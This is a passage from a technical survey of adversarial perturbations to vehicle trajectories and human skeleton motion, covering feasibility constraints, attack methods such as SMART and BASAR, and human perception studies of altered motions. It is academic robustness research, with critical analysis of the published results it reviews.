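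The left term brings the altered future into contact with the ego vehicle. The right term keeps the average forecast from the altered past, *ȳ*(*X̃*), close to the average forecast from the original past, *ȳ*(*X*). Hagenus explains that the target is the model's own forecast rather than the recorded future because forecasting models make errors on unaltered data too, and the search shouldn't have to correct those errors.

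The test's success depends on whether the altered car's new path hits the ego vehicle and whether the forecast shows that collision, not on the car's recorded future. The vehicle model generates the new path from the altered past, so the path is always reachable under that model.

When the attacks changed control inputs, 72 per cent of the altered paths ended in a collision, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of the predicted paths. The largest displacement in the observed past averaged at most 7 centimetres. The forecast covers 1.2 seconds, so the ego vehicle would have very little time to react once it recognised the danger. Attacks on positions had similar collision rates, between 71 and 74 per cent, but these rates are weak evidence about real driving. In Hagenus's example with free positions, a single future point jumps onto the ego vehicle's path and the rest of the trajectory doesn't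 follow.

The result is weaker evidence against the forecaster than it seems, because the observed past hardly changes and most of the difference between a safe path and a crash arises after the moment of prediction. If the thesis's count is right, most of these collisions must also involve cars that were standing still. From rest, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared moves a car about 1.6 metres in 1.2 seconds, which may be enough to cause a collision if the car is waiting at the edge of the ego vehicle's lane.

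A waiting driver can pull out at any moment, and 7 centimetres of earlier movement may give no useful warning. The test therefore shows that a dangerous future can follow an almost unchanged past, but not that the forecaster should have assigned that future a high probability. A better test would check whether the car pulls out in the hundred predicted paths about as often as real drivers do.

### When the right answer changes in images

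In image classification, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) uses the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for inputs whose true class changes while the model's answer stays the same. The definition relies on an oracle, such as a human judge, to supply the true class of any image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) contrasts invariance-based examples with ordinary adversarial examples, where the model's answer changes but the true class doesn't. A classifier can be vulnerable to both kinds.

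Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also tested a classifier that, for 87 per cent of test images, provably keeps its original answer as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they altered images so that people read them as a different digit. The classifier agreed with the human readers on 60 per cent of the images altered by a program and only 12 per cent of those altered by hand, so on many of them the guaranteed answer was wrong.

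A displacement limit for cars can fail in the same way. If the altered car can no longer turn left, a forecaster that still predicts the turn is wrong but scores well against the recorded future. Tramèr and colleagues prove that no easy choice of distance solves this for images. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because it could be used to classify any image by its nearest labelled example.

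Motion is easier to check than images in one respect, because a vehicle model can rule out some answers, such as an impossible turn, without a human judge. But an altered past rarely has a single right answer, since a driver who can still turn may choose not to. Li and colleagues add that forecasting models output continuous coordinates instead of classes, which makes a successful attack harder to define.

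The experiments with digits also suggest a risk in training forecasters on perturbed inputs. Tramèr and colleagues found that classifiers trained to resist ordinary adversarial examples became worse at detecting real changes of class. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), no method at the time improved detection of these changes while preserving robustness to ordinary perturbations. A forecaster trained to predict the recorded turn after every altered approach might likewise learn to ignore signs that a car is going too fast to turn. Developers could reduce this risk by discarding training examples whose recorded manoeuvre has become impossible, or by replacing the recorded future with one the altered car could follow.

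## How are the limits of the body built into perturbed human motion?

A simple vehicle model with two control inputs does much to keep a perturbed car trajectory drivable, but the human body has no equally simple model. Bones keep their length, joints have a limited range, and limbs need time to speed up and slow down, so changing one joint in one frame can break several limits at once.

A search over skeleton poses has few numbers to change, and fixing the bone lengths reduces them further. *SMART* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) uses a skeleton with 25 joints and 24 bones, which has 75 coordinates per frame. Each fixed bone length removes one degree of freedom, leaving 51. Six of those only move or turn the whole body, which leaves 45 for changing the pose, and joint limits restrict the range of those.

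### Moving two joints by one centimetre

Suppose a person holds one arm straight out with the palm up, so that the elbow can bend the forearm upwards but not downwards. The upper arm is 30 centimetres long and the forearm 25. A search leaves the shoulder in place and moves the elbow and the wrist by 1 centimetre each:

| Elbow moves | Wrist moves | Upper arm | Forearm | Elbow angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
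| Towards the shoulder | Away from the shoulder | 29 cm | 27 cm | Straight |
| Up | Down | 30.02 cm | 25.08 cm | 6.5° beyond straight |
| Down | Down | 30.02 cm | 25 cm | Bent by 1.9° |

The first alteration makes the forearm 8 per cent longer, which is physically impossible. The second barely changes the bone lengths but bends the elbow the wrong way. The third produces a pose anyone could hold. A displacement limit of 1 centimetre allows all three, and adding a bone-length limit excludes only the first.

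Even the third pose may be impossible to reach in time, because shifting the wrist by 1 centimetre in a single frame requires a very abrupt movement. The tester therefore has to limit the movement between poses as well as the poses themselves.

### Putting a price on violations

*Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2019) was an early attempt to restrict joint displacement, bone length and jitter together. It clipped the displacements and realigned the bones during the search for a perturbation. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition*, object that realigning the bones might spoil the perturbation just found.

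The 2021 version of SMART, by Wang and colleagues, avoids this by making violations part of the loss. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=0.4\,L_{\text{label}}+0.6\,\big(0.3\,L_{\text{motion}}+0.7\,L_{\text{bone}}\big)$$

The first term falls as the recogniser moves away from the correct label. *L*<sub>bone</sub> is the squared difference between the altered and original bone lengths, averaged over the frames. The comparison is frame by frame because tracking errors make the bones in the recordings vary slightly. With *q* for the original joint positions, *q̂* for the altered ones and two dots for acceleration, the motion term is

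$$L_{\text{motion}}=0.6\,\lVert q-\hat q\rVert^2+0.4\,\lVert \ddot q-\ddot{\hat q}\rVert^2$$

Wang and colleagues also tried matching velocity, jerk and the rate of change of jerk. Matching position, velocity and acceleration together restricted the search too much, and the highest derivative brought only small gains. The 2019 version gives the spine joints twice the weight of the others, because jitter in the torso makes a motion look less natural than jitter elsewhere.

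Penalising differences from the original motion's accelerations reduces jitter without favouring weaker versions of fast movements such as jumps. Keeping all accelerations low would be simpler, but it would damage these movements. Suppose a jumper's hips accelerate upwards at 15 metres per second squared. A penalty on squared acceleration is 225 for the original jump and 196 for a weaker one at 14, so minimising it favours the weaker jump. A penalty on the difference from the original is 0 for the original jump and 1 for the weaker one.

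SMART fooled five recognisers on three datasets. Its average success rate was between 97 and 99 per cent when any wrong label counted as a success, and between 72 and 90 per cent when the recogniser had to output a wrong label that Wang and colleagues had chosen at random in advance.

But a penalty doesn't forbid violations, so the search can still lengthen a bone slightly if that helps to change the label. The loss also has no term for joint angles, so nothing in it directly penalises bending a joint the wrong way. In still images, Wang and colleagues saw the spine bend in an unnatural zigzag when they penalised displacement and bone length but not acceleration. The full loss largely removed the zigzag.

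Zheng and colleagues require nearly unchanged bone lengths, small changes in joint angle and limited changes in speed. These constraints are meant to let an attacker perform the altered action in front of a surveillance camera, for example so that the system labels a kick as drinking water. The method gives each constraint a multiplier, which it adjusts during the search according to how badly the motion violates that constraint. They report that the attack succeeded every time against both recognisers they tested, with almost no violations.

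Even so, a small change in angle keeps the pose possible only if the joint has room to move in that direction. The elbow of the outstretched arm was already at its limit, so a change of a few degrees in the wrong direction made the pose impossible. A tester therefore needs to enforce the joint's anatomical limit as well as a limit on the size of the change.

A perturbed motion can be feasible for a human without keeping the original bone lengths. *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition* (2021) alters only bone lengths, so its search has about 30 dimensions, and finds that changing long bones near the base of the spine is effective. If the altered lengths stay constant throughout the motion and within the human range, the motion could belong to a person of a different build. A recogniser that fails on such a motion has a weakness that matters in use.

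### Predicting where a person will move

Duan and colleagues adapted SMART's penalties to systems that predict a person's future poses. Their search maximises

$$L_{\text{pred}}-0.5\,\big(L_{\text{temp}}+L_{\text{bone}}\big)$$

where *L*<sub>pred</sub> is the prediction error, *L*<sub>temp</sub> the change in the joints' velocities and accelerations, and *L*<sub>bone</sub> the change in bone length. As printed, the bone formula subtracts one total length from another, so a stretched bone could cancel out a shortened one. Their description compares the bones one by one, so the formula is probably a slip.

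The search also has a hard displacement limit, defined as a fraction of the shortest side of a box around the moving body. The strictest setting, 1 per cent, allows each coordinate to change by up to about 3 or 4 millimetres.

Duan and colleagues used three datasets. Human3.6M covers 15 kinds of action, the Carnegie Mellon motion-capture library has more sport, and 3DPW contains indoor and outdoor recordings. The table gives the average error per joint, in millimetres, for predictions 0.4 seconds ahead, before and after perturbation at the strictest setting.

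| Predictor | Human3.6M | Carnegie Mellon | 3DPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Trajectory Dependency | 61 → 155 | 47 → 108 | 66 → 104 |
| TrajectoryCNN | 61 → 208 | 43 → 119 | 60 → 129 |
| History Repeats Itself | 58 → 178 | 43 → 149 | 86 → 186 |

Across all predictors and prediction times, the strictest setting raised the error by 22 to 295 per cent. The perturbations harmed predictions of gentle activities more than predictions of vigorous ones. In one example, all the predictors forecast that a sitting person would stand up.

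Duan and colleagues then removed the penalties in turn. The next table gives the results for Learning Trajectory Dependency on Human3.6M, where the unperturbed error was 62 millimetres. The accelerations are based on the assumption that the published figures are in millimetres per frame squared, at 25 frames per second.

| Penalties | Error at 0.4 s (mm) | Average change per bone (mm) | Average change in acceleration (m/s²) |
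|---|---|---|---|
| None | 213 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Velocity and acceleration | 176 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Bone length | 177 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Both | 157 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

With both penalties, the change in acceleration fell by almost 90 per cent, but the perturbation still caused nearly two thirds of the extra error. This is good evidence that the predictors' errors don't depend mainly on violent jolts or stretched limbs. But the figures are averages, and some individual frames may have changed more. Duan and colleagues noticed that the altered person appears to shake when the frames are played as an animation.

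Some of the error may be a reasonable response to the altered input, as with the car forecaster that assumed a constant speed. When the search could alter only the last observed frame, the errors of Learning Trajectory Dependency and TrajectoryCNN at 0.4 seconds rose by about 40 millimetres. Moving a joint by 3.3 millimetres in that frame changes its apparent speed by 3.3 millimetres per frame. A predictor that continued at the new speed would be 36 millimetres further off after ten frames, or up to 63 millimetres if the joint moved by that much in all three dimensions.

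### Projecting onto possible poses

BASAR, a method by Diao, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *BASAR*, replaces penalties with hard limits on bone length and joint angle. It doesn't need the recogniser's gradients, only its final labels. The search starts from a different motion that the recogniser already labels differently from the original, and then repeats three steps:

1. It takes a small random step to explore the boundary between the labels.
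2. It moves the altered motion towards the original, as long as the label stays wrong.
3. It projects the result onto the nearest motion whose poses are all possible.

With *x̃* for the motion before the projection, *x′* for the projected motion and *ẍ* for the original accelerations, the third step solves

$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert\tilde x-x'\rVert+w\,\lVert\ddot x-\ddot x'\rVert$$

$$\text{such that}\quad B'_i=B_i,\qquad \theta_j^{\min}\le\theta'_j\le\theta_j^{\max},\qquad \text{the label stays wrong}$$

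Here *B*<sub>i</sub> is the length of bone *i*, *θ*<sub>j</sub> the angle of joint *j*, and *w* the weight on matching the accelerations. Satisfying both kinds of limit is difficult when the search works with positions, so BASAR converts the skeleton into joint angles. Changing the angles can't change a bone's length, and each joint limit becomes an interval. BASAR adjusts the angles and then calculates the joint positions from them, much as a vehicle model calculates a path from control inputs.

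Diao and colleagues tested three recognisers on HDM05, a high-quality motion-capture dataset, and NTU60, a much noisier one recorded with Kinect cameras. Every attack fooled the recogniser. The table shows the percentage of altered motions that stayed within the bone-length and joint limits in every frame.

| Recogniser | HDM05, with projection | HDM05, without | NTU60, with projection | NTU60, without |
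|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 99.55 | 0 | 4.68 | 1.82 |
| MS-G3D | 0.13 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| SGN | 60.52 | 0 | 28.95 | 4.55 |

For ST-GCN on HDM05, the projection worked almost perfectly. For MS-G3D, only about one of the 700 altered motions was within the limits. The likely reason is that when a projected motion no longer fools the recogniser, BASAR moves it part of the way back towards the unprojected one. Blending two skeletons can break the limits even if one skeleton obeys them. For example, if a 25-centimetre forearm points in directions 60 degrees apart in two poses, placing the wrist halfway between its two positions shortens the forearm to about 22 centimetres.

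The measured bone lengths support this explanation. For MS-G3D, they deviated by an average of 1.78 per cent with projection and 1.81 per cent without it, so the search must have undone most of the correction. MS-G3D also uses the bones explicitly as input, so correcting them may have removed whatever made the attack work.

Diao and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples with physically possible poses are common in human motion. Their results support this for ST-GCN and SGN on HDM05, but not for MS-G3D. The 100 per cent success rate is therefore misleading as a measure of robustness to feasible motion. A tester should count only the successes within the limits, though a better search might find more. It would also help to know how many of the unaltered NTU60 recordings pass the same check.

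Passing the check doesn't make a motion feasible either. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a possible motion as one in which each pose is possible. Suppose an elbow at rest bends by 90 degrees between two frames, a thirtieth of a second apart. Both poses pass, but the forearm needs an angular acceleration of about 1,400 radians per second squared, twice the highest that Pereira and Althoff measured. BASAR discourages such jumps by keeping accelerations close to those in the original motion, but it sets no maximum. Adding measured limits on angular speed and acceleration would rule these jumps out.

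### Staying among natural motions

SMART and BASAR both keep the altered motion close to one original. *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this doesn't ensure quality. Natural motions are sparse among all possible sequences of joint positions, so most sequences close to a natural motion are unnatural. Following a recogniser's gradients makes this worse, because they point towards a different label regardless of whether the resulting motion is natural.

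A team led from Durham University developed a method that uses a diffusion model, which learns what natural motions look like by learning to remove noise from them. In each round, the method adds the same kind of noise to the original and the altered motion. The diffusion model then removes a little of it from each, treating the original as an example of its true action and the altered motion as an example of a randomly chosen false one. The difference between the results determines how the altered motion changes next. The method uses the action recogniser only to check whether it mislabels the altered motion yet.

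To measure quality without reference to the original, Chang and colleagues propose a score they call physiological naturalness. Muscles activate smoothly, so they expect natural joint movements to have a low fourth derivative, which is the rate of change of jerk. With *J*(*t*) for the position of a joint and *T* for the length of the motion, they define the score as

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T\frac{d^4J(t)}{dt^4}\,dt$$

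As written, this integral equals the difference between the final and initial jerk, divided by *T*, so any shaking in between would cancel out. The published scores presumably use the size of the fourth derivative at each moment, which is extremely sensitive to jitter. At 30 frames per second, moving a joint by 1 millimetre in one frame changes its acceleration by 1.8 m/s², but the fourth derivative of its position by almost 4,900 m/s⁴.

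The table compares the diffusion method with SMART. Lower values are better in the last two columns, and the results for the first two datasets are averages over four recognisers. 100STYLE is a motion-capture dataset of 100 movement styles.

| Dataset | Method | Success | Physiological naturalness | Variation in bone length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100STYLE | SMART | 34% | 111 | 4.0 |
| 100STYLE | Diffusion | 100% | 16 | 3.1 |
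| HDM05 | SMART | 73% | 992 | 35.8 |
| HDM05 | Diffusion | 99.8% | 184 | 30.4 |
| NTU60 | SMART | 68% | 404 | 36.9 |
| NTU60 | Diffusion | 100% | 396 | 39.9 |

The diffusion method produced much smoother motions on the two cleaner datasets. On NTU60 the smoothness scores are almost equal, probably because noise in the recordings hides the difference. SMART kept bone lengths steadier on NTU60, and against one recogniser, SkateFormer, on the other two datasets. This makes sense because SMART penalises changes in bone length, while the diffusion method has no explicit rule about them.

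SMART's success rates are low partly because the recognisers added random noise to their inputs as a defence, which disrupts attacks that follow gradients. When Chang and colleagues adapted SMART to the noise, its success against one recogniser on 100STYLE rose from 43 to 81 per cent. But its naturalness score worsened from 98 to 341, and its bone-length variation from 4.0 to 32.6, so the diffusion method kept its advantage in quality. The comparison leaves out BASAR, the only one of these methods that projects onto hard limits.

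The naturalness score measures smoothness, not feasibility. A person standing still scores almost perfectly, and a real jump scores worse than a slow wave. The score also doesn't show whether the altered motion has become a different action. The diffusion model pulls the motion towards a false label, and on 100STYLE the labels are styles of movement that may differ only slightly, so the recogniser's new answer may sometimes be correct.

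Like limits based on typical driving, a diffusion model can steer the search away from feasible but rare movements, such as stumbles and falls, if its training recordings contain few of them.

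## How do people judge whether a perturbed motion is real?

A program can check whether a bone keeps its length, but not how a motion looks to a person. Researchers who perturb skeletons therefore often show the results to volunteers and ask three different questions.

| Test | What observers do | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Label test | Watch an altered motion and choose between its original label and the recogniser's wrong one | The original label is still correct, so the recogniser made a mistake |
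| Naturalness test | Rate an altered motion, or say which of two looks more natural | The alteration doesn't make the movement look strange |
| Side-by-side test | Compare an altered motion with its original | The alteration is imperceptible |

If nobody can tell an altered motion from its original, it must also show the same action and look equally natural. The reverse isn't true. Drinking while kneeling is still drinking and looks natural, but nobody would confuse it with drinking while standing. None of the tests measures whether a human body could perform the motion.

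### Fifty people watch BASAR's motions

Diao and colleagues ran all three tests on BASAR, which is designed to keep every altered pose within the body's limits. They recruited 50 people aged 20 to 54, of whom 88 per cent were male and 86 per cent were under 30. About a quarter had research expertise in action recognition or adversarial attacks, but background had no obvious effect on the answers.

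Diao and colleagues took all the motions from HDM05, the cleanest dataset in their experiments. They left out NTU60 and a set of skeletons extracted from YouTube videos because a preliminary study showed that people could hardly tell whether motions in those datasets had been attacked. The results therefore apply only to clean recordings.

In the label test, observers watched 45 altered motions for six seconds each, 15 for each of three recognisers. They chose the original label 79.64 per cent of the time. The figure was 88.13 per cent for motions that fooled ST-GCN, 83.33 for MS-G3D and 67.47 for SGN. SGN is harder to fool, so BASAR had to make larger alterations, which more often changed what people saw.

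These percentages overstate how often observers recognised the original action, because someone who guesses between two labels is right half the time. If observers guessed whenever they didn't recognise the action, they recognised it in about 59 per cent of trials overall and only 35 per cent for SGN. Some of SGN's new labels may therefore have been as reasonable as the old ones. But the label test included no unaltered motions for comparison, and some of HDM05's 130 kinds of action are so similar that people might have confused a few of them in the original recordings too.

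The naturalness test used 60 pairs of motions, one made by BASAR with its projection onto possible poses and the other by BASAR without it. Observers watched each pair side by side twice and answered "left", "right" or "can't tell". They found the projected motion more natural in 85 per cent of cases. The projection also keeps accelerations close to those of the original motion, so the preference may come as much from reduced jitter as from correct bones and joints. Because the test compared two altered motions, it does not show whether either looked like a real person.

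In the side-by-side test, observers saw 40 pairs of motions and knew that the one on the left was always the original. The one on the right was either an altered version or a second copy of the original. After watching each pair twice, for six seconds each time, observers said whether the two motions looked the same. They said yes for 89.90 per cent of the altered motions, all of which came from attacks on ST-GCN and MS-G3D. Diao and colleagues think some of SGN's altered motions look natural on their own but would be unlikely to look the same as the originals side by side, so including them would probably have lowered the figure.

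### Did observers see nothing, or were they cautious?

To remove people who answered at random, Diao and colleagues discarded anyone who scored below 80 per cent on the identical pairs. This doesn't catch a bored participant who answers "same" every time, because that person scores 100 per cent on the identical pairs and inflates the share of alterations that seem imperceptible. If a quarter of participants did this and the rest missed 80 per cent of the alterations, the published figure would be 85 per cent.

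Honest observers can also differ in how sure they need to be before they report a difference. Psychologists separate this caution from the ability to see the difference with a measure called *d′*:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

*H* is the share of altered pairs that observers call different, *F* is the share of identical pairs that they wrongly call different, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A *d′* of zero means observers can't tell altered pairs from identical ones.

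Here *H* is about 0.10. Diao and colleagues say that most people were close to 100 per cent correct on identical pairs, so *F* may have been around 0.02, which gives a *d′* of about 0.8. An observer with this sensitivity and no preference for either answer would be right about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If *F* had also been 0.10, *d′* would be zero. Without a published value of *F*, the figure of 89.90 per cent is compatible both with observers who saw no difference and with observers who noticed faint differences but seldom reported them.

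### Impossible motions that people missed

Diao and colleagues also split the side-by-side results by whether the motions stayed within the body's limits on bone length and joint angle. Observers failed to distinguish 94.63 per cent of the motions within the limits from their originals, compared with 84.69 per cent of those that broke the limits.

Observers noticed the impossible motions almost three times as often, but they still missed more than four in five. A perturbation can therefore go unnoticed and still make a motion impossible. A tester who used this side-by-side test to check feasibility would have accepted most of the impossible motions.

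The figure of 94.63 per cent is harder to interpret. Half the pairs came from attacks on MS-G3D, but BASAR's projection almost never brought the motions from those attacks within the limits. Either nearly all the motions counted as within the limits came from attacks on ST-GCN, or the group includes every projected motion, whether or not the projection worked. In the first case, the gap between the two figures may have little to do with the limits, because BASAR had to move the joints almost six times as far to fool MS-G3D as to fool ST-GCN. This doesn't affect the figure of 84.69 per cent, since those motions broke the limits either way.

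Diao and colleagues point out that the violations people missed were very small. Without projection, bone lengths changed by an average of 0.66 per cent for ST-GCN and 1.81 per cent for MS-G3D, or 1.7 and 4.5 millimetres in a 25-centimetre forearm. A Kinect camera often makes larger errors than this, so some of these motions may amount to a feasible motion plus measurement error. A recogniser that fails on them could fail in use too. But to establish this, we have to measure the violation, because we can't tell from observers' answers how large it was or which limit the motion broke.

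### Which errors do people notice?

People can recognise human movement from very little information. *Visual Perception of Biological Motion and a Model for Its Analysis* (Johansson, 1973) found that ten or twelve moving points of light can give a vivid impression of someone walking, running or dancing. Citing later research on this ability, Chang and colleagues argue that observers are highly sensitive to unnatural movement. This sensitivity depends on the kind of error and on where the observer is looking.

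In *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, Reitsma and Pollard (2003) tested how well people detect errors in animated jumps. Jumps are useful for this because physics almost completely determines the body's path through the air. Apart from air resistance, only gravity acts on the body, so its centre of mass keeps a constant horizontal velocity and accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. Observers detected errors in horizontal velocity more easily than errors in vertical velocity, and added accelerations more easily than added decelerations, even though both are equally impossible in mid-air.

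Whether people notice a change in limb length depends heavily on attention. Harrison, Rensink and van de Panne (2004), in *Obscuring Length Changes During Animated Motion*, changed the lengths of an animated figure's limbs as it moved. Observers could perceive a 3 per cent change when they gave the limb their full attention, but could miss changes of more than 20 per cent when they did not. For a 25-centimetre forearm, these thresholds are 7.5 millimetres and 5 centimetres.

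BASAR's average changes in bone length were below even the 3 per cent threshold, which probably explains why so many impossible motions passed. Some bones may have changed by more than the average, but an observer comparing two whole skeletons can't give every bone full attention.

Jitter seems to bother people more than small changes in bone length. Wang and colleagues compared SMART with versions that left out some of its penalties. Observers preferred the full version, then the one penalising displacement and changes in acceleration, then the one penalising only displacement, and lastly the one penalising displacement and changes in bone length. A researcher who adjusts an attack until it looks right will therefore probably remove the jitter long before correcting the bone lengths.

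### The recogniser affects what people see

Wang and colleagues recruited 41 people aged 18 to 37 for their own study. In the label test, observers chose the original label 93.32 per cent of the time. The figure was 86.77 per cent on HDM05 and 96.38 per cent on MHAD. MHAD has only 11 actions, which are presumably easier to tell apart.

In the side-by-side test, observers couldn't distinguish 81.9 per cent of the altered motions from the originals. Wang and colleagues also played the motions at a third of normal speed, so that fast kicks and jumps wouldn't hide the alterations.

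They then compared SMART with two other attacks on HDM05. One was designed for time series in general and did not account for how bodies move. The other, CIASA, was the early skeleton attack that clips displacements and realigns the bones. All three fooled the recognisers at least 98 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of altered motions that observers failed to distinguish from the originals.

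| Recogniser attacked | SMART | General time-series attack | CIASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRNN | 42.22 | 36.67 | 32.22 |
| ST-GCN | 90.00 | 87.50 | 90.00 |
| 2s-AGCN | 80.83 | 35.33 | 49.33 |

All three attacks were about equally hard to notice when they targeted ST-GCN. When they targeted HRNN, an older type of network, observers noticed most of the alterations from each attack. This is probably because ST-GCN fails after tiny changes, which are hard to notice even when the attack ignores how humans move. An imperceptibility score therefore depends on the recogniser as well as the attack.

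This undermines Diao and colleagues' claim that BASAR outperforms SMART. They base it on the side-by-side test, which 89.90 per cent of BASAR's motions passed, compared with 80.83 per cent of SMART's on the same dataset. But BASAR's motions came from attacks on ST-GCN and MS-G3D, and SMART scored 90.00 per cent when it attacked ST-GCN. A fair comparison would use the same recognisers and observers.

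### When the originals are already noisy

In *Bones of Contention*, Cao, Ye and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind AdvDO) used three datasets recorded with Kinect cameras, the kind of data that the BASAR and SMART studies excluded. They rejected HDM05 as outdated, small and prone to artefacts. Their main attack alters only the joints that most influence a recogniser.

The study recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and discarded any answer given in under eight seconds. In the label test, 92.5 per cent chose the original label for altered motions. In the naturalness test, participants rated 30 unaltered and 30 altered motions from 1 to 5. The two sets received similar ratings, with no statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.08).

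A non-significant difference doesn't show that the two sets looked equally natural. To show that, Cao and colleagues would need to set the largest difference in ratings that would be unimportant, then show that the true difference is smaller. Similar ratings may also mean that the originals looked poor, because noise in the Kinect recordings makes even unaltered skeletons jitter. The result may still apply to systems that use such cameras, but better sensors would probably make the alterations easier to see.

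Participants also saw an unaltered and an altered motion together and had to say which was real. Only 32.19 per cent answered correctly. The attack does confuse people, as Cao and colleagues conclude, but the result also suggests that the alteration was visible, because observers who could see no difference would be right about half the time. These observers chose the altered motion about twice as often as the real one, so something about it must have attracted them. Someone who learned what that was could reverse the answers and be right 68 per cent of the time.

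Cao and colleagues also used the naturalness ratings to choose their perturbation set. When they let any coordinate change by more than 0.4 on their scale, the average rating fell below neutral, so they set the limit at 0.4. This keeps obviously strange motions out of the test, but it bases the limit on what people notice in a noisy stick figure rather than on what a body can do.

Their second attack shows why a test shouldn't always require changes to be imperceptible. It puts a person's legs in a sitting, crouching, kneeling or half-kneeling pose while the arms continue as before. Anyone could see the difference, yet the naturalness ratings again did not differ significantly from those of unaltered motions (*p* = 0.06). Without any further search, the new leg poses fooled six recognisers on 5 to 37 per cent of motions, depending on the recogniser and the pose.

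The attack doesn't check whether the combined body would keep its balance. But people drink while kneeling, and a recogniser that no longer classifies this as drinking has a fault that will matter in use. This perturbation would fail a side-by-side test, even though it's more informative than many imperceptible ones.

### Judging a motion without its original

Someone who monitors a recognition system sees each motion once and has no original for comparison. Chang and colleagues came closest to this situation. They gave volunteers batches of motions showing the same action, some altered and some not, and asked them to pick the ones that had most likely been attacked, with no time limit.

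Volunteers picked out the altered motions from Chang and colleagues' diffusion method less often than those from the other attacks, which fits the method's smoother movement on clean data. But the text doesn't give percentages or the number of volunteers, so the study is more useful as a model for future tests than as evidence of how visible the alterations are.

### Drivers rate simulated traffic

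Judging a driving scene is different because observers must consider how several road users respond to one another. In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 30 licensed drivers aged 18 to 60 to rate 12 videos from their simulator tests of automated vehicles.

Two programs generated the scenes, rather than altering recorded ones. The first chose starting positions for the surrounding vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and the second controlled their movements to provoke a dangerous situation. One version of the second program rewarded road users for getting closer to the ego vehicle, so some aggressive driving was to be expected.

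For each video, participants rated the realism of the surrounding vehicles' paths on a five-point scale from "very unrealistic" to "very realistic". The median rating was above neutral for all 12 videos, and the mean was below neutral for one. Agreement between raters, measured by a weighted version of Fleiss' kappa, was 0.714. In its basic form, kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where *P<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. The weighted version treats "neutral" and "slightly realistic" as a smaller disagreement than "very unrealistic" and "very realistic".

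A kappa of 0.714 is high for a subjective question and suggests that the raters had a shared idea of realism, but it doesn't show that they were right. The paper mentions no videos of recorded traffic for comparison, so it's unclear whether the raters would also have called real traffic in this simulator "slightly realistic" or rated it much higher.

Participants who rated a video below neutral had to explain why. One wrote, "I don't think this would happen in the real world", probably about two cars that changed lanes at the same time and collided. Another complained that vehicles "were constantly changing lanes". Both comments are about how drivers usually behave. Cars can collide while changing lanes, so the first rater may have found the scene unnatural even though it was feasible. The ratings would have been easier to use if participants had been asked separately whether a car could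 do this and whether drivers do.

The number of videos limits the study more than the number of raters does. If 22 per cent of all generated scenes looked unrealistic, a random selection of 12 would contain none of them about one time in twenty.

### Would a safety driver notice in time?

None of these studies tested whether a safety driver, who sits in an automated vehicle ready to take over, would notice a perturbed motion soon enough to act. Observers in the skeleton studies usually had at least six seconds to watch and no time limit for answering, whereas the whole forecast in Schumann and colleagues' left-turn experiment covered 1.2 seconds. A safety driver sees the scene only once, without knowing that anything is wrong, while watching the rest of the road. The experiment on limb lengths suggests that people can miss large changes in those conditions.

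In other ways, the studies may make alterations harder to see than in real life. Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin (1998), in *Perception of Human Motion with Different Geometric Models*, showed people pairs of motions and asked whether they were the same. People noticed differences more easily on a solid-looking figure than on a stick figure. An alteration that looks real on a stick figure might therefore look wrong on a real person.

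Overhead drawings of vehicle paths have a similar weakness. On a map that shows 100 metres of road across 1,000 pixels, an undrivable jump of 20 centimetres moves the car by only two pixels.

A more useful experiment would show scenes one at a time, at normal speed and from the driver's seat, with unaltered scenes mixed in. Participants would press a brake pedal as soon as something looked wrong. Researchers could then compare when participants braked with the last moment the vehicle could still have stopped in time. At 50 kilometres an hour, each second of delay adds about 14 metres to the stopping distance.

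## How likely must a person's behaviour be before a failure counts?

Someone sitting beside a robot arm can jerk an elbow into it at any moment, but people rarely do. Kinematic limits establish only that the motion is feasible. To decide how much weight to give a failure on it, a tester also needs some measure of how closely the behaviour resembles what people ordinarily do.

Any single cut-off on such a measure is hard to defend. A strict one keeps the search close to recorded behaviour, where most robots already perform well, while a loose one admits wild flailing, which can defeat almost any robot. The choice can also decide which of two robots looks safer. Suppose a tester looks for the most harmful behaviour at three levels of naturalness and scores the harm from 0 to 1:

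| Naturalness of the behaviour | Worst harm, robot A | Worst harm, robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 (ordinary) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 (unusual) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0 to 0.4 (bizarre) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Robot A looks safer with a cut-off of 0.8, and robot B with a cut-off of 0.4.

He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, propose reporting the whole curve instead. Each point on the curve, or frontier, is a behaviour for which no other behaviour is both more natural and more harmful. The area under the curve is a single score, with a smaller area meaning a more robust robot. In the example, the area is 0.66 for robot A and 0.42 for robot B.

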